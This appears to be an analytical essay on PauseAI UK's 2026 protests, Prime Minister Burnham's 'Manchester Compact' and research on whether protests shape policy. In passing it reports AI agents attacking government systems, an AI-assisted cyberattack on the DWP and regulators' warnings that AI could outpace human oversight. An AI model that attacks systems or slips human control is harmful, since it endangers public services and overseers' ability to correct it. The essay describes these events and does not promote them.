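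Campaigners had much less success with domestic law. At the same conference the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the necessary data centres and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by its owners, which is different from a ban on training.

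PauseAI UK has also tried to change a bill that the government supports. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. PauseAI UK wanted an amendment so that AISI would hear about attacks that used AI in new ways. By June 2026 it had sent written evidence to the bill's committee and was looking for MPs and peers to propose the change. It had also started a campaign for a law on developers' liability for harm.

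On 30 November the government promised its own amendment with a different purpose, committing ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, had just made that gap embarrassing. PauseAI UK can't take credit for this amendment, but its own proposal became more topical because Burnham thought AI had assisted the attack. If the final law gives AISI a place in the reporting system, comparing the law's wording with PauseAI UK's evidence would be a good test of the group's influence.

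### How fast are the marches growing?

PauseAI UK estimated in June 2026 that attendance at its protests had doubled very roughly every seven months. These are the available figures for London:

| Date | Protest | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | First PauseAI UK protest, at Google DeepMind | 2 |
| May 2024 | Before the Seoul summit | About 20 |
| February 2025 | Before the Paris summit | About 20 |
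| June 2025 | At Google DeepMind | About 60 |
| February 2026 | March with Pull the Plug | About 300 |
| September 2026 | At Downing Street | Unknown |
| 21 November 2026 | March to Downing Street | About 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | March by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | "Hundreds" |

The first figure comes from Joseph Miller, the chapter's director. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), he says that a fellow campaigner organised the first protest and "there were just the two of us". The February 2026 figure is for the march at its peak. Transformer reports that Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day, including the assembly afterwards.

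The doubling time is the number of months between two protests divided by the number of doublings in turnout, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the turnouts. From June 2025 to February 2026 attendance grew fivefold, or 2.3 doublings in eight months, so it doubled about every three and a half months. From February to November it grew by a factor of 3.3, or 1.7 doublings in nearly nine months, so it doubled about every five months. Attendance grew faster in both periods than PauseAI UK claimed. The group also met its June 2026 target of holding a protest at least twice the size of February's within about six months.

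These figures suggest that growth is slowing, but that depends on how one counts the February march. About half of the 300 people came with Pull the Plug. If one counts only PauseAI's half, attendance doubled every six months up to February and every three months or so after it, so growth was speeding up. The starting point matters just as much, because attendance did not grow at all between May 2024 and February 2025.

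The numbers have risen in jumps, at least one of which had an outside cause. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, gave the 10% warning about human extinction. There were also reports that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. Miller told Foot that the campaign had been growing steadily until "suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

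Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days. PauseAI UK then demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street, on Tuesday 15 September according to Foot or Wednesday 16 September according to IBTimes UK. Two months later about 1,000 people marched. If at least 20,000 people had signed up, at most about one in 20 of them marched.

The November marchers walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street and asked for an international treaty. Most of them were young, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Venezuelan newspaper CiudadCCS. One marcher wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence and, like PauseAI, cited the ozone treaty as a precedent.

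The march on 5 December followed a similar route, but it should not be counted as part of PauseAI's growth. Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for civil disobedience, organised it with Pull the Plug, and Mills put the turnout in the hundreds. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* focused on present harms, including copyright theft, and did not mention a pause. The organisers also offered pay-what-you-can coaches, so the turnout is a slightly weaker sign of commitment.

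PauseAI UK hopes for a march of a million people, which is ten doublings from November's 1,000. The table shows when that march would happen at different growth rates, and how many people would march when the G20 leaders meet in Manchester in November 2027.

| Attendance doubles every | March in November 2027 | A million marchers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, as PauseAI UK estimates | 3,300 | September 2032 |
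| 5 months, as from February to November 2026 | 5,300 | Early 2031 |
| 3.2 months, counting only PauseAI's half in February | 13,000 | Mid-2029 |

The November 2027 column is more useful than the last column because it covers one year instead of several. Even at the fastest rate, the crowd outside the G20 hosted by Burnham would be far smaller than those at London's biggest marches. The dates for a million marchers are not very reliable, because a million is about one in 70 people in the UK and a campaign usually recruits the most worried people first.

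### What moved Burnham?

Burnham had said little about AI before he took office. In early July 2026, shortly before Burnham became prime minister, Naughton (2026) wondered in *The six principles of AI* whether he had thought much about it, and added that if so, "he's been keeping it to himself". On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that humans had to remain in control of the technology.

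He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 to agree during Britain's presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four parts:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and can intervene;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

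AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

The compact would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model. Fournes had wanted a summit to agree a pause. Burnham, like Sunak in 2023, offered a summit to reach an international agreement, but no pause. A rule that humans must keep control could lead to a halt if experts decided that nobody could control the next generation of models. Burnham did not draw that conclusion, and he told the MPs he did not want to suggest all was doom.

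Burnham was unusually specific about where his warning had come from. In the transcript that the Labour MP Byrne published the same day, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham listed conversations with the leading AI companies, advice from AISI and talks with other leaders, but not protesters. He said that some people in the companies had become worried about the pace and thought "intervention is needed".

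The dates support him. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), sent him their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on the Sunday, and he read parts of it to the committee on the Monday. They warned that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were highly uncertain. Companies were already using AI to build their next models, and the directors did not know whether AI might eventually do this without people, known as recursive self-improvement. They also saw no reliable evidence that present safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

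The letter arrived the day before a scheduled appearance, so it is unlikely to have changed the prime minister's mind by itself. Officials more likely prepared it to support something he had already decided to say. But AISI had been testing frontier models for three years and had other chances to alarm him. In one of its evaluations, for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, as PauseAI notes.

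By then Burnham also had a real attack to deal with, and any prime minister would have had to say something about AI that week. Hackers had forced DWP services offline the previous week, and he said there was evidence that AI had helped them. He told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the Bank of England had flagged risks from frontier models the same week. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that, two days after Burnham spoke, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account as a precaution.

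Parliament was also pressing Burnham. Byrne's committee had published a report on AI safety a fortnight earlier, and Byrne thought Burnham's principles resembled many of those in the report. The resemblance is some evidence of influence, though AISI and the companies were also discussing similar principles.

Campaigners made no progress on other demands. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had called in September for a dedicated AI bill, and that Burnham wanted international principles first. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, also published a plan that month for protecting people from harmful uses of AI. The government was due to reply by 14 November. On 17 November, campaign groups including Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE wrote to Burnham to complain that it had not done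 so. In his speech on 30 November, he said far more about losing control of future systems than about the discrimination that concerned these groups.

Burnham had promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 two months before the November march, so the march could not have started any of this. At most, it could have made his language stronger or led him to speak sooner. His staff almost certainly knew about the march, because it ended at Downing Street, but nobody has published evidence that it affected what he said.

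The September protest came before his promise, but a minister's speech from the same week suggests that the government was listening to the people who build AI. Louise Haigh, Burnham's deputy, told a trade union conference on 15 September that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people "at the forefront" of developing the technology. Coxon's resignation probably helped prompt both her speech and the surge in PauseAI's membership. If so, the two would have happened close together even if ministers had never heard of the protest.

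Burnham may have had political reasons to leave protesters out of his account, since a prime minister looks more authoritative when he cites experts. He also helped the campaigners' case by saying it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since he took office. If he meant its importance to the public, a growing march could have been one of the signs he noticed, along with the headlines and the letter from the 70 parliamentarians.

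As a matter of judgement, there is about a 2% chance that Burnham would not have made his call without the November march. There is perhaps a 15% chance that the campaigning of 2026 as a whole noticeably changed what he proposed, or when. Most of that 15% reflects the possible influence of the letter about the G20, so ControlAI and the politicians it worked with have a better claim to credit than the marchers.

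### Are British voters worried about AI, or does it affect their votes?

Polls that ask about AI directly can measure how worried people are, but not how important they think AI is compared with other issues. This limits both ControlAI's 2023 poll and later research unconnected to any campaign. In a survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people in the UK said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier.

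Pollsters can better measure how much an issue matters to people by asking them to name the most important issues facing the country without showing them a list. The polling company Ipsos does this regularly. In 2025 its respondents mostly named immigration, the economy and the health service, and AI ranked far below these. So although people wanted AI regulation, they did not treat it as a priority.

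Those figures predate Coxon's resignation, the rogue agents and the attack on the DWP, so AI's salience has probably risen since. The rise may not help PauseAI much. Someone whose benefits arrive late because of a cyberattack has much more reason to want better computer security than a treaty on training frontier models. Pollsters would have to ask people which AI problem they had in mind before a minister could read the results as support for a pause.

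The government's behaviour in the autumn suggests that it did not fear losing votes over AI regulation. Narayan told reporters at his party's conference that Britain did not need a bill, a few weeks after tens of thousands of people had joined PauseAI's campaign. By the end of November Burnham was expressing much more worry in public, but he still put the bill off. If ministers had thought that many voters would punish them for the delay, they would probably have at least promised a date.

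## What do studies find about protest and government agendas?

Protest can draw more attention to an issue from journalists and politicians, but the usual effect is small, and most recent protest movements have hardly changed public opinion. The best evidence of a large effect comes from the American Tea Party rallies of 2009, which won votes for the Republicans and moved some members of Congress to the right. Nearly all of this research concerns movements much larger than PauseAI, but it gives a rough idea of how much influence to expect from a protest before examining any particular claim.

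### Why is the effect of protest hard to measure?

People tend to protest about an issue when it is already becoming more important. Whatever prompts them to protest may also draw ministers' attention, as in Britain in spring 2023, so ministers' interest in the issue would often grow even without a protest.

Politicians can also influence protesters. *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest* (Walgrave and Vliegenthart, 2012) reports that a 1999 study by Soule, McAdam and colleagues found that American protests over women's issues followed congressional hearings rather than causing them. A hearing gives campaigners a date and an audience. The AI summits did the same for PauseAI, which held many of its early protests just before or during one. Many older studies could not detect this order of events because they counted protests and hearings by the year, so a hearing in February and a march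 in November would look simultaneous.

Researchers also prefer to study movements that won or became famous. Suppose 100 campaigns hold protests, and governments give ten of them what they want. A historian who studies only those ten will find a protest before every victory. To learn whether the protests helped, the historian would also need to know about the 90 failures and about similar issues on which nobody protested. If governments also acted on one in ten of the issues without protests, the protests made no difference.

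Reviews of the research suggest that this kind of comparison is rare. Amenta, Caren and Su (2010) complained that studies seldom compared even a few movements or issues. In 2009, Katrin Uba analysed 74 studies of political outcomes and could assign nearly every one to a single policy issue. Her results also suggested that a movement's influence depends on the political system it faces, so American findings may not apply to Britain. Clear successes, such as those in Eastern Europe in 1989, are easier to find in dictatorships than in democracies, according to *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a post on a statistics blog.

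### Do protests get issues onto the agenda?

Walgrave and Vliegenthart dealt with some of these problems by studying every issue at once. They collected records of 3,839 demonstrations in Belgium between 1993 and 2000 from police archives and two newspapers, and sorted them into 25 issues. They also sorted 10,556 parliamentary questions, 5,088 government decisions, 1,198 laws and about 180,000 news items into the same issues. They could then check whether an issue got more attention in the week after a demonstration than its recent history would predict.

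This method includes protests that failed and puts events in order, but it cannot rule out every shared cause. If a scandal provokes a march on Sunday and a cabinet discussion on Friday, the march will still appear to have caused the discussion.

Walgrave and Vliegenthart found that each demonstration increased the number of government decisions on its issue by 0.7% the following week. The government made about two decisions every three weeks on an average issue, so producing one extra decision would take roughly 200 demonstrations.

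The size of demonstrations seemed to matter more for laws. When the average demonstration on an issue was 1,000 people larger, parliament passed about 0.9% more laws on that issue over the next three months. This result is shaky because it is statistically significant only in a test for increases, and would not be in the more usual test for a change in either direction.

The effects were much larger for campaigns on the environment, peace, development aid, transport and nuclear power. The groups behind these campaigns had fewer members and less money than groups such as trade unions, and mostly lacked seats on government advisory committees. Each additional demonstration on one of their issues raised the number of parliamentary questions about that issue by 12.6%. Parliament received about one question a week on the environment, so this increase amounts to about one extra question for every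 eight demonstrations. On other issues, demonstrations had no clear effect on the number of questions.

PauseAI has more in common with the Belgian environmentalists than with the unions, which is mildly encouraging for it. But the Belgian records contain no demonstrations about science, only four about communication and information, and thirteen about energy, so they are poor evidence on how politicians respond to protests about a new technology.

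Party manifestos mattered more than demonstrations. When an issue took up one more percentage point of the manifestos, the government took 5.5% more decisions on it. About eight more demonstrations would have had the same effect, but only for a week, whereas the manifestos applied for years. A campaign that got a paragraph on AI into a governing party's manifesto might therefore achieve more than one that held a march every month.

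King, Bentele and Soule studied US congressional hearings on rights issues from 1960 to 1986, including abortion and the rights of elderly and disabled people. According to Walgrave and Vliegenthart, the study found that Congress held more hearings on an issue when there was more protest about it. The study accounted for news coverage, public opinion, court cases and the strength of campaign organisations, but it compared protests and hearings within the same year, so the hearings could have prompted some of the protests.

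Other American studies suggest that protest influences what Congress discusses more than what it enacts. Olzak and Soule found no direct effect of environmental protest on legislation. King, Cornwall and Dahlin found that the women's suffrage movement had the most influence early in the legislative process. Protesters can draw attention to a neglected issue, but expert testimony does more than protest to make the resulting policy workable, according to LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning*, an article on the American environmental movement. This supports PauseAI's choice to leave the details of a treaty to specialists.

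#### The part played by the news

Some of the effect in Belgium came through the news. Larger demonstrations led to more coverage of their issues on television and in newspapers, and politicians then paid more attention to those issues. Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues found a similar link in six West European countries, where coverage of protests led to more parliamentary questions (*The Media as a Dual Mediator of the Political Agenda Setting Effect*).

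*Making their mark?*, by Wouters and Lefevere, examined television news around the time of 1,277 Belgian protests between 2003 and 2019. Most of the protests did not change how much attention the news gave to the issue, but a considerable share were followed by a significant increase, especially when attention was already rising.

Protesters may succeed by acting when attention to their issue is already rising, but that attention might have kept rising without them. PauseAI's surge in September 2026 is a good example, because the dangers of AI were already in the news when the surge began.

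### How do politicians react to news of a protest?

An experiment can avoid the problem of timing, because the researchers decide who sees which protest. Wouters and Walgrave ran one with 269 Belgian politicians in spring 2015, including 12 ministers and six party leaders. About two thirds of the politicians they contacted took part, a very high rate for this kind of research.

Each politician watched two fictional television reports, about a minute long, on a demonstration for a faster and more humane asylum procedure. The researchers made 32 versions of the report, which differed, for example, in whether all the marchers shared that demand or some wanted peace in Syria instead, and in whether the crowd was calm or broke shop windows. After each report, the politicians answered questions on scales from 0 to 10 about how much the protest interested them, whether they agreed with it and whether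 they would consider acting on it.

The table gives the average change in points when each WUNC feature was high rather than low.

| Feature of the protest | Importance of the issue | Agreement | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Unity | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Numbers | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Commitment | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The effects of commitment could be due to chance, as could the effects of worthiness on importance and action. The other effects are probably real but modest. Politicians' average agreement score was 6.4 when all four features were high, compared with 5.3 when all four were low.

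Politicians' existing beliefs mattered far more. Wouters and Walgrave calculated that the most sympathetic kind of politician would rate the protest's importance at 9.4, and the least sympathetic at 3.0. The features of the protest affected both kinds about equally. A large, united march might therefore make a hostile politician slightly less hostile, but would rarely turn one into an ally.

Every politician in the experiment saw a protest, so the results show that some protests persuade better than others, but not whether a protest is better than none. The politicians also answered right after watching, and saying they would consider asking a parliamentary question is much easier than asking one. Outside the experiment, many would never have seen the report. An ordinary march therefore probably affects an ordinary politician less than the table suggests.

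The choice of subject may have had the opposite effect. Belgian parties had argued about asylum for years, and Wouters and Walgrave expected protests on newer issues to change minds more easily, which is plausible but which they did not test.

### How can rain measure the effect of a protest?

In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used rainfall to study real protests almost as if their size had been assigned at random. The Tea Party, a new conservative movement that opposed high taxes and the government's spending after the financial crisis, held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. It rained in only some places, and fewer people go to a rally in the rain.

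An example with invented numbers shows how the method works. Comparing towns that had big rallies with towns that had small ones would be misleading, because a party usually has more supporters in the towns with big rallies and would win more votes there anyway. Instead, take 200 similar towns that have all planned a rally for the same day. It rains in half of them. These are the averages:

| | Dry towns | Wet towns | Difference |
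|---|---|---|---|
| People at the rally | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Votes for the party at the next election | 3,200 | 3,000 | 200 |

Rain falls on towns regardless of their politics, so the rainy and dry towns should otherwise have voted alike. The dry towns had 100 more people at the rally and later gave the party 200 more votes, or two extra votes for each extra person at the rally.

The calculation depends on rain affecting votes only by keeping people at home. Suppose television crews also avoided the wet towns, and 50 of the extra votes in the dry towns came from viewers who would have seen the same report whatever the size of the crowd. The larger crowds would then account for only 150 votes, or 1.5 per person. Rain could also make a rally miserable, so that fewer of the people who attended stayed involved. Madestam and colleagues acknowledged both possibilities. If either is true, the rallies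 still affected the vote, but the estimate per protester is wrong.

They applied the method to 2,758 American counties, 588 of which had significant rain that day. They compared counties where rain was about equally likely in April and adjusted for differences in population, income and past votes. Rain cut turnout at rallies roughly in half. In the dry counties, the share of the population that protested was 0.082 percentage points higher, and the share that voted Republican in the November 2010 House elections was 1.04 points higher.

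The same division as in the example gives almost 13 extra Republican votes per extra protester. Madestam and colleagues estimate 12.6, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21. They also checked that rainy and dry counties had voted alike before the rallies. When they repeated the analysis with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, they found no overall effect as large for any of those dates.

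House members from dry districts also cast about one more conservative vote than similar members from wet districts, out of 24 votes that a conservative group scored in 2010. Democrats from dry districts were more likely to retire.

#### Signal or organisation?

These results fit poorly with the idea that protest works mainly by informing politicians of what voters want. Politicians can see that it is raining and should not mistake low turnout for a lack of support. If they did, polls and letters should correct the mistake over time, but the effect on House members was at least as large in 2010 as in 2009.

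Madestam and colleagues think that the rallies worked mainly by bringing together people who then kept campaigning. By 2010 the dry counties had about 13% more local organisers per head than the rainy ones, and about twice as many people attended the next year's rallies there. Shortly before the election, the share of people who strongly supported the movement was about 6 percentage points higher in dry districts. One extra protester could have brought in a dozen votes over 18 months by recruiting friends, knocking on doors and starting a local group.

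This is probably the best evidence for PauseAI's strategy of using protests to organise people who are already worried. It gives less support to the claim that a minister who sees a march will infer that many voters care.

The Tea Party also had advantages that PauseAI lacks. It held rallies in more than 500 counties on one day, several national organisations supported it, and its followers could vote Republican. A British voter who wants a pause has no equally obvious party to vote for.

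### Have recent protests changed public opinion?

The Tea Party is famous partly because it succeeded, so it may not be typical. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, studied a broader group of movements. They searched a database of about 110,000 American protests from January 2017 to May 2022 for sudden jumps in activity on each topic. They found 14 movements this way, selected for their size rather than their success. These included the Women's Marches, a climate strike, the March for Our Lives for gun control, and the protests after police killed George Floyd in 2020. The largest drew more than 4 million people in its first two weeks, and the smallest drew fewer than 30,000.

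The researchers compared opinion before and after each movement began, and between counties with and without protests. One of their surveys included interviews with about 500,000 people over 18 months, so they could have detected quite small changes.

People posted on Twitter and searched Google much more about the protesters' issues, but activity on both sites returned to normal within about two weeks. The share of Americans who named the issue as one of the country's most important problems also rose for a few months. This increase hardly appeared for marches that organisers had planned well in advance, and it was no clearer in counties with protests than in counties without them. The news events that set off the other protests may therefore explain most of it.

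Gethin and Pons found that opinions on policy barely changed. For the 14 movements together, they could rule out an average change of more than 1 percentage point in counties with protests relative to counties without them. They also found no overall effect on whether people intended to vote or on support for Donald Trump.

The protests after Floyd's death were the exception. Liberal views on race became about 4 percentage points more common across the country, but Gethin and Pons could not separate the effect of the protests from that of the killing and its enormous news coverage. Two of the Women's Marches and the March for Our Lives were larger and changed little, so size does not explain the difference.

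Gethin and Pons compared counties, so their study misses any effect that reaches the whole country through national news. Americans also had firm views on guns, immigration and race before the protests began, whereas many people have thought much less about AI. The study measured public opinion rather than politicians' attention, so it would miss the effect of a march that failed to persuade voters but prompted a minister to ask for a briefing.

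Gethin and Pons measured different things from the Tea Party study, so the two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Madestam and colleagues looked at votes, organisers and beliefs up to 18 months after a rally, while Gethin and Pons mostly looked at opinion over the following weeks and months. Gethin and Pons also described many recent protests as spontaneous, with no stable leadership, whereas the Tea Party left local groups behind it. Lasting organisation may explain the difference in results, although nobody has tested this directly.

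Other studies have mixed results. Gethin and Pons list several that found protests helped the party closest to the protesters in local elections. In *Agenda seeding* (2020), Wasow linked nonviolent Black-led protests in the 1960s to more news coverage, more speeches in Congress and a higher Democratic vote nearby. But Gethin and Pons also cite work finding that the first Earth Day, in 1970, increased long-term support for the environment only among people who were of school age at the time. Findings on the Floyd protests also differ. One group of researchers found no greater change in racial attitudes where there were more protests, while another found that the Democrats gained more votes there.

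### When is protest more likely to have an effect?

Larger crowds help protests influence politicians and journalists. Size mattered in the Belgian records and in the experiment, and McAdam and Su found that it mattered more for congressional votes during the Vietnam War than the number of protests did. Large crowds are much less reliable for persuading the public, since millions of people joined the Women's Marches with little effect on public opinion.

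News coverage seems close to necessary for a protest to reach politicians who are not its direct target, and protesters only partly control that coverage. Jennings and Saunders, in *Street demonstrations and the media agenda*, argue that size, violence, social conflict and a triggering event all help to keep an issue in the news. A peaceful campaign can turn out more people and prepare for a triggering event, but it cannot decide when one happens or what else is in the news. Walgrave and Vliegenthart found that frequent protests affected television coverage more when a few big stories were not dominating the news.

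Sympathetic politicians are also often present when protest influences an agenda. Soule and King found that the number of organisations campaigning for women's equal rights affected the introduction of bills in American states, but that the effect depended on how strong the Democrats were. It is difficult to separate cause from effect here, because allies can turn a protest's demands into a bill, but a government with many allies might have introduced the bill anyway. The experiment suggests that protest can also make politicians a little more sympathetic.

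Protesters can mobilise existing public support. Costain and Majstorovic found that the American women's movement influenced Congress only through public opinion. The Tea Party rallies increased the Republican vote without noticeably reducing the Democratic one, so much of the gain probably came from conservatives who would not otherwise have voted. In Britain, most people tell pollsters that they want AI regulated, but they do not treat it as a priority. Campaigners might therefore gain more by making AI a higher priority for the public than by trying to change what people think about it.

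Protest probably also has more influence when the parties have not taken fixed positions. This is the least well tested of the conditions, though it fits the strong effect of politicians' existing views in the Belgian experiment. AI meets this condition better than asylum or gun control, because politicians from several British parties have signed the campaigners' letters.

However, researchers including Amenta and colleagues argue that movements find it harder to change policies that are very expensive. A debate or briefing on AI takes almost no government money, but a pause on frontier AI could mean giving up investment, tax revenue and influence. The research therefore gives campaigners more reason to hope for a debate or briefing than for a pause.

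### How far do the findings apply to small AI protests?

About half of the Belgian demonstrations that Walgrave and Vliegenthart studied appeared only in police archives, and these averaged 566 participants. Those that both newspapers and the police recorded averaged 7,000. PauseAI's 2026 marches, with 300 people in February and 1,000 in November, would not be unusually small among these demonstrations, but its protests of 20 people before the Seoul and Paris summits would be near the bottom of the range.

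Very small protests are the hardest to judge because records tend to leave them out. Reporters and police are more likely to notice large crowds, so the small protests in a database are often unusual in some way. For example, Politico covered PauseAI's first protest in Brussels, which had five people, because the campaign was new and strange. A second protest of the same size would have had less chance of coverage. Television may also give a protest very little time. The amount of coverage varies a great deal even among the protests that get any (Wouters, 2013, *From street to screen*).

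In the politicians' experiment, the large demonstration had about ten times as many people as the small one and raised the importance politicians gave to the issue by 0.35 points on a scale of 10. If each tenfold increase has the same effect, growing from 300 marchers to 1,000 would add about 0.18 points. This is a guess, since nobody tested crowds of those sizes, but it suggests that PauseAI's growth in 2026 had little effect on politicians by itself.

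The Tea Party's rallies involved a much larger share of the population than November's march of 1,000 people. They drew an average of 815 people in each county that had one, but those counties were much smaller than London, and the rallies took place all over the country at once. About 0.16% of Americans in the counties studied took part, equivalent to more than 100,000 people in Britain. Even if each of the November marchers had the same effect as a Tea Party protester, they would bring in about 12,600 votes, or an average of 19 in each of the 650 constituencies.

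The findings on public opinion apply more clearly to small protests. If movements of several hundred thousand people could not shift American views by 1 percentage point, a march of 1,000 is very unlikely to shift British ones. A march of that size has perhaps a 1% chance of changing national opinion on AI enough for a good poll to detect. It has a better chance, roughly 10 to 20%, of leading to at least one parliamentary question or ministerial discussion that would not otherwise have happened. The second estimate relies on the Belgian figures for outsider campaigns and could easily be too high, because British MPs have many other reasons to talk about AI.

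PauseAI UK could provide much better evidence about its own work than any of these studies can. It wants 20 volunteers in every constituency but cannot recruit them everywhere at once. If it chose the first 100 constituencies at random, researchers could later compare how often the MPs for those constituencies and other MPs raised AI in Parliament. Both groups would have seen the same news and the same new AI models, so the volunteers would almost certainly have caused any clear difference between them.

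## Did public protest change government policy on earlier technologies?

Protest probably helped to limit nuclear power in several countries, keep genetically modified (GM) crops out of most European fields and end fracking in England. It did not win a freeze on nuclear weapons, despite a very large American campaign for one. In the first three cases, governments could act without waiting for a rival power, and officials could refuse permission for something companies had not yet built or planted. A lasting pause on frontier AI would need agreement between rivals, so the freeze campaign, which failed, is the closest of these precedents.

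### Nuclear power

In the 1970s, people in most rich democracies protested against new nuclear power stations. They wanted governments to cancel particular reactors and, increasingly, to give up nuclear power altogether. They used similar methods in each country, including marches, lawsuits and occupations of building sites, so political scientists have studied the protests to learn why similar campaigns get different results.

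*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compared four countries. *Political Process Approach* (Honda, 1997) explains that Kitschelt classified each state by whether critics could get into the political system and whether the government could carry out its decisions. Critics could get in through, for example, a range of parties or a parliament that could defy ministers. Carrying out decisions is easier for a government with a centralised administration, strong control of the economy and courts that depend on ministers. The last column gives the average delay, by 1984, to reactors originally due to open between 1976 and 1980.

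| Country | Open to critics? | Able to carry out its plans? | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | 26 months |
| United States | Yes | No | 86 months |
| France | No | Yes | 16 months |
| West Germany | No | No | 56 months |

Delays were longest in countries where governments had trouble carrying out their plans. Protesters there could obstruct the existing policy even when they could not replace it.

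In West Germany a few hundred protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in early 1975, and several thousand returned after police cleared it. About 10,000 people demonstrated at Brokdorf the following year. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, describes how politicians in the governing parties then began to disagree about nuclear power, and how judges noticed the disagreement. The court in the Brokdorf case asked how it could identify the public interest when politicians had not agreed on what it was. In 1977 courts ordered work to stop at four sites.

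Lawsuits permanently closed only one German plant, Mülheim-Kärlich. But officials took longer over permits so that they would hold up in court, and stricter safety rules required more steel, concrete and engineering. One estimate put the cost of German nuclear electricity at 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.1 without court delays or changes in safety rules. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than forecasters had expected, so many of the delayed reactors were no longer needed. The authorities issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982.

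French protesters turned out in larger numbers but achieved almost nothing. Between 40,000 and 60,000 people went to the site of an experimental reactor at Malville in July 1977, where the protest ended in violence with the police. The movement lost much of its credibility. It also got little help from political leaders, who were largely united behind nuclear power, or from the courts, which would mostly consider only whether officials had followed the correct procedure.

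A shortage of domestic energy does not explain the difference between France and Germany very well. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* notes that both countries relied on imports, France for 75% of its energy and Germany for 58%. Economics is a better rival explanation, since reactors became more expensive and less necessary at the same time. Kolb replies that protest caused part of the expense, which is convincing for Germany, though nobody knows exactly how much protest added. It is also risky to infer that protests caused cancellations because the two occurred close together. Piazza and Perretti (2019) found that American protests increased after a company cancelled a reactor, apparently because the victory encouraged activists.

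Kolb also compared 18 countries by the share of planned reactors that never went into service. The strength of the protest movement by itself had no statistically significant relationship with this share. Disagreement among politicians had the strongest relationship, and movements did better when they were trying to stop a country's first reactor. In Denmark, the prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from polls in 1976 that the public strongly opposed nuclear power. He declared that nuclear power would need broad public support. In Ireland, about 15,000 people attended an anti-nuclear festival in 1978 near the site of a planned nuclear plant. The main opposition party withdrew its support for nuclear power in May 1980, and the energy minister postponed the plant the same month. Neither country ever built a nuclear power plant.

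These results need some caution because eighteen countries is a small sample. The countries without reactors also tended to have hostile voters and divided politicians, so it is hard to separate the causes. Kolb's measure also includes reactors that companies might have cancelled anyway when demand slowed. But *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative chapter by other researchers, similarly concludes that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protest is enough to change nuclear policy.

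The results have lasted better in some countries than others. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power gradually, but Sweden still runs six reactors and its government wants more. A German coalition that included the Greens, a party with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, agreed to a slow phase-out. Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the nuclear plants in 2010, then changed course after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when there were huge protests and the Greens threatened to win state elections. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023.

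*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) estimates that protests made this final phase-out 10 to 30 percentage points more likely. Harrison has taken part in AI protests and spent only two to four hours on each case, so the figure is a rough guess. It may be too low if one counts the protests of the 1970s, because without them the Green party that Merkel feared might not have existed.

### The nuclear freeze

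The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, began drafting the proposal in December 1979. Several peace groups were already asking the United States alone to stop. Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg told these groups most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop.

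Forsberg was right about public opinion. In polls from 1983, an average of 72% of Americans supported a freeze and 20% opposed it. The campaign collected more than 2.3 million signatures and won nine of ten state referendums in autumn 1982. On 12 June 1982, demonstrators filled New York's Central Park. Wittner puts the crowd at nearly a million, while Macmillan's *Calling to Halt* puts it at about three-quarters of a million.

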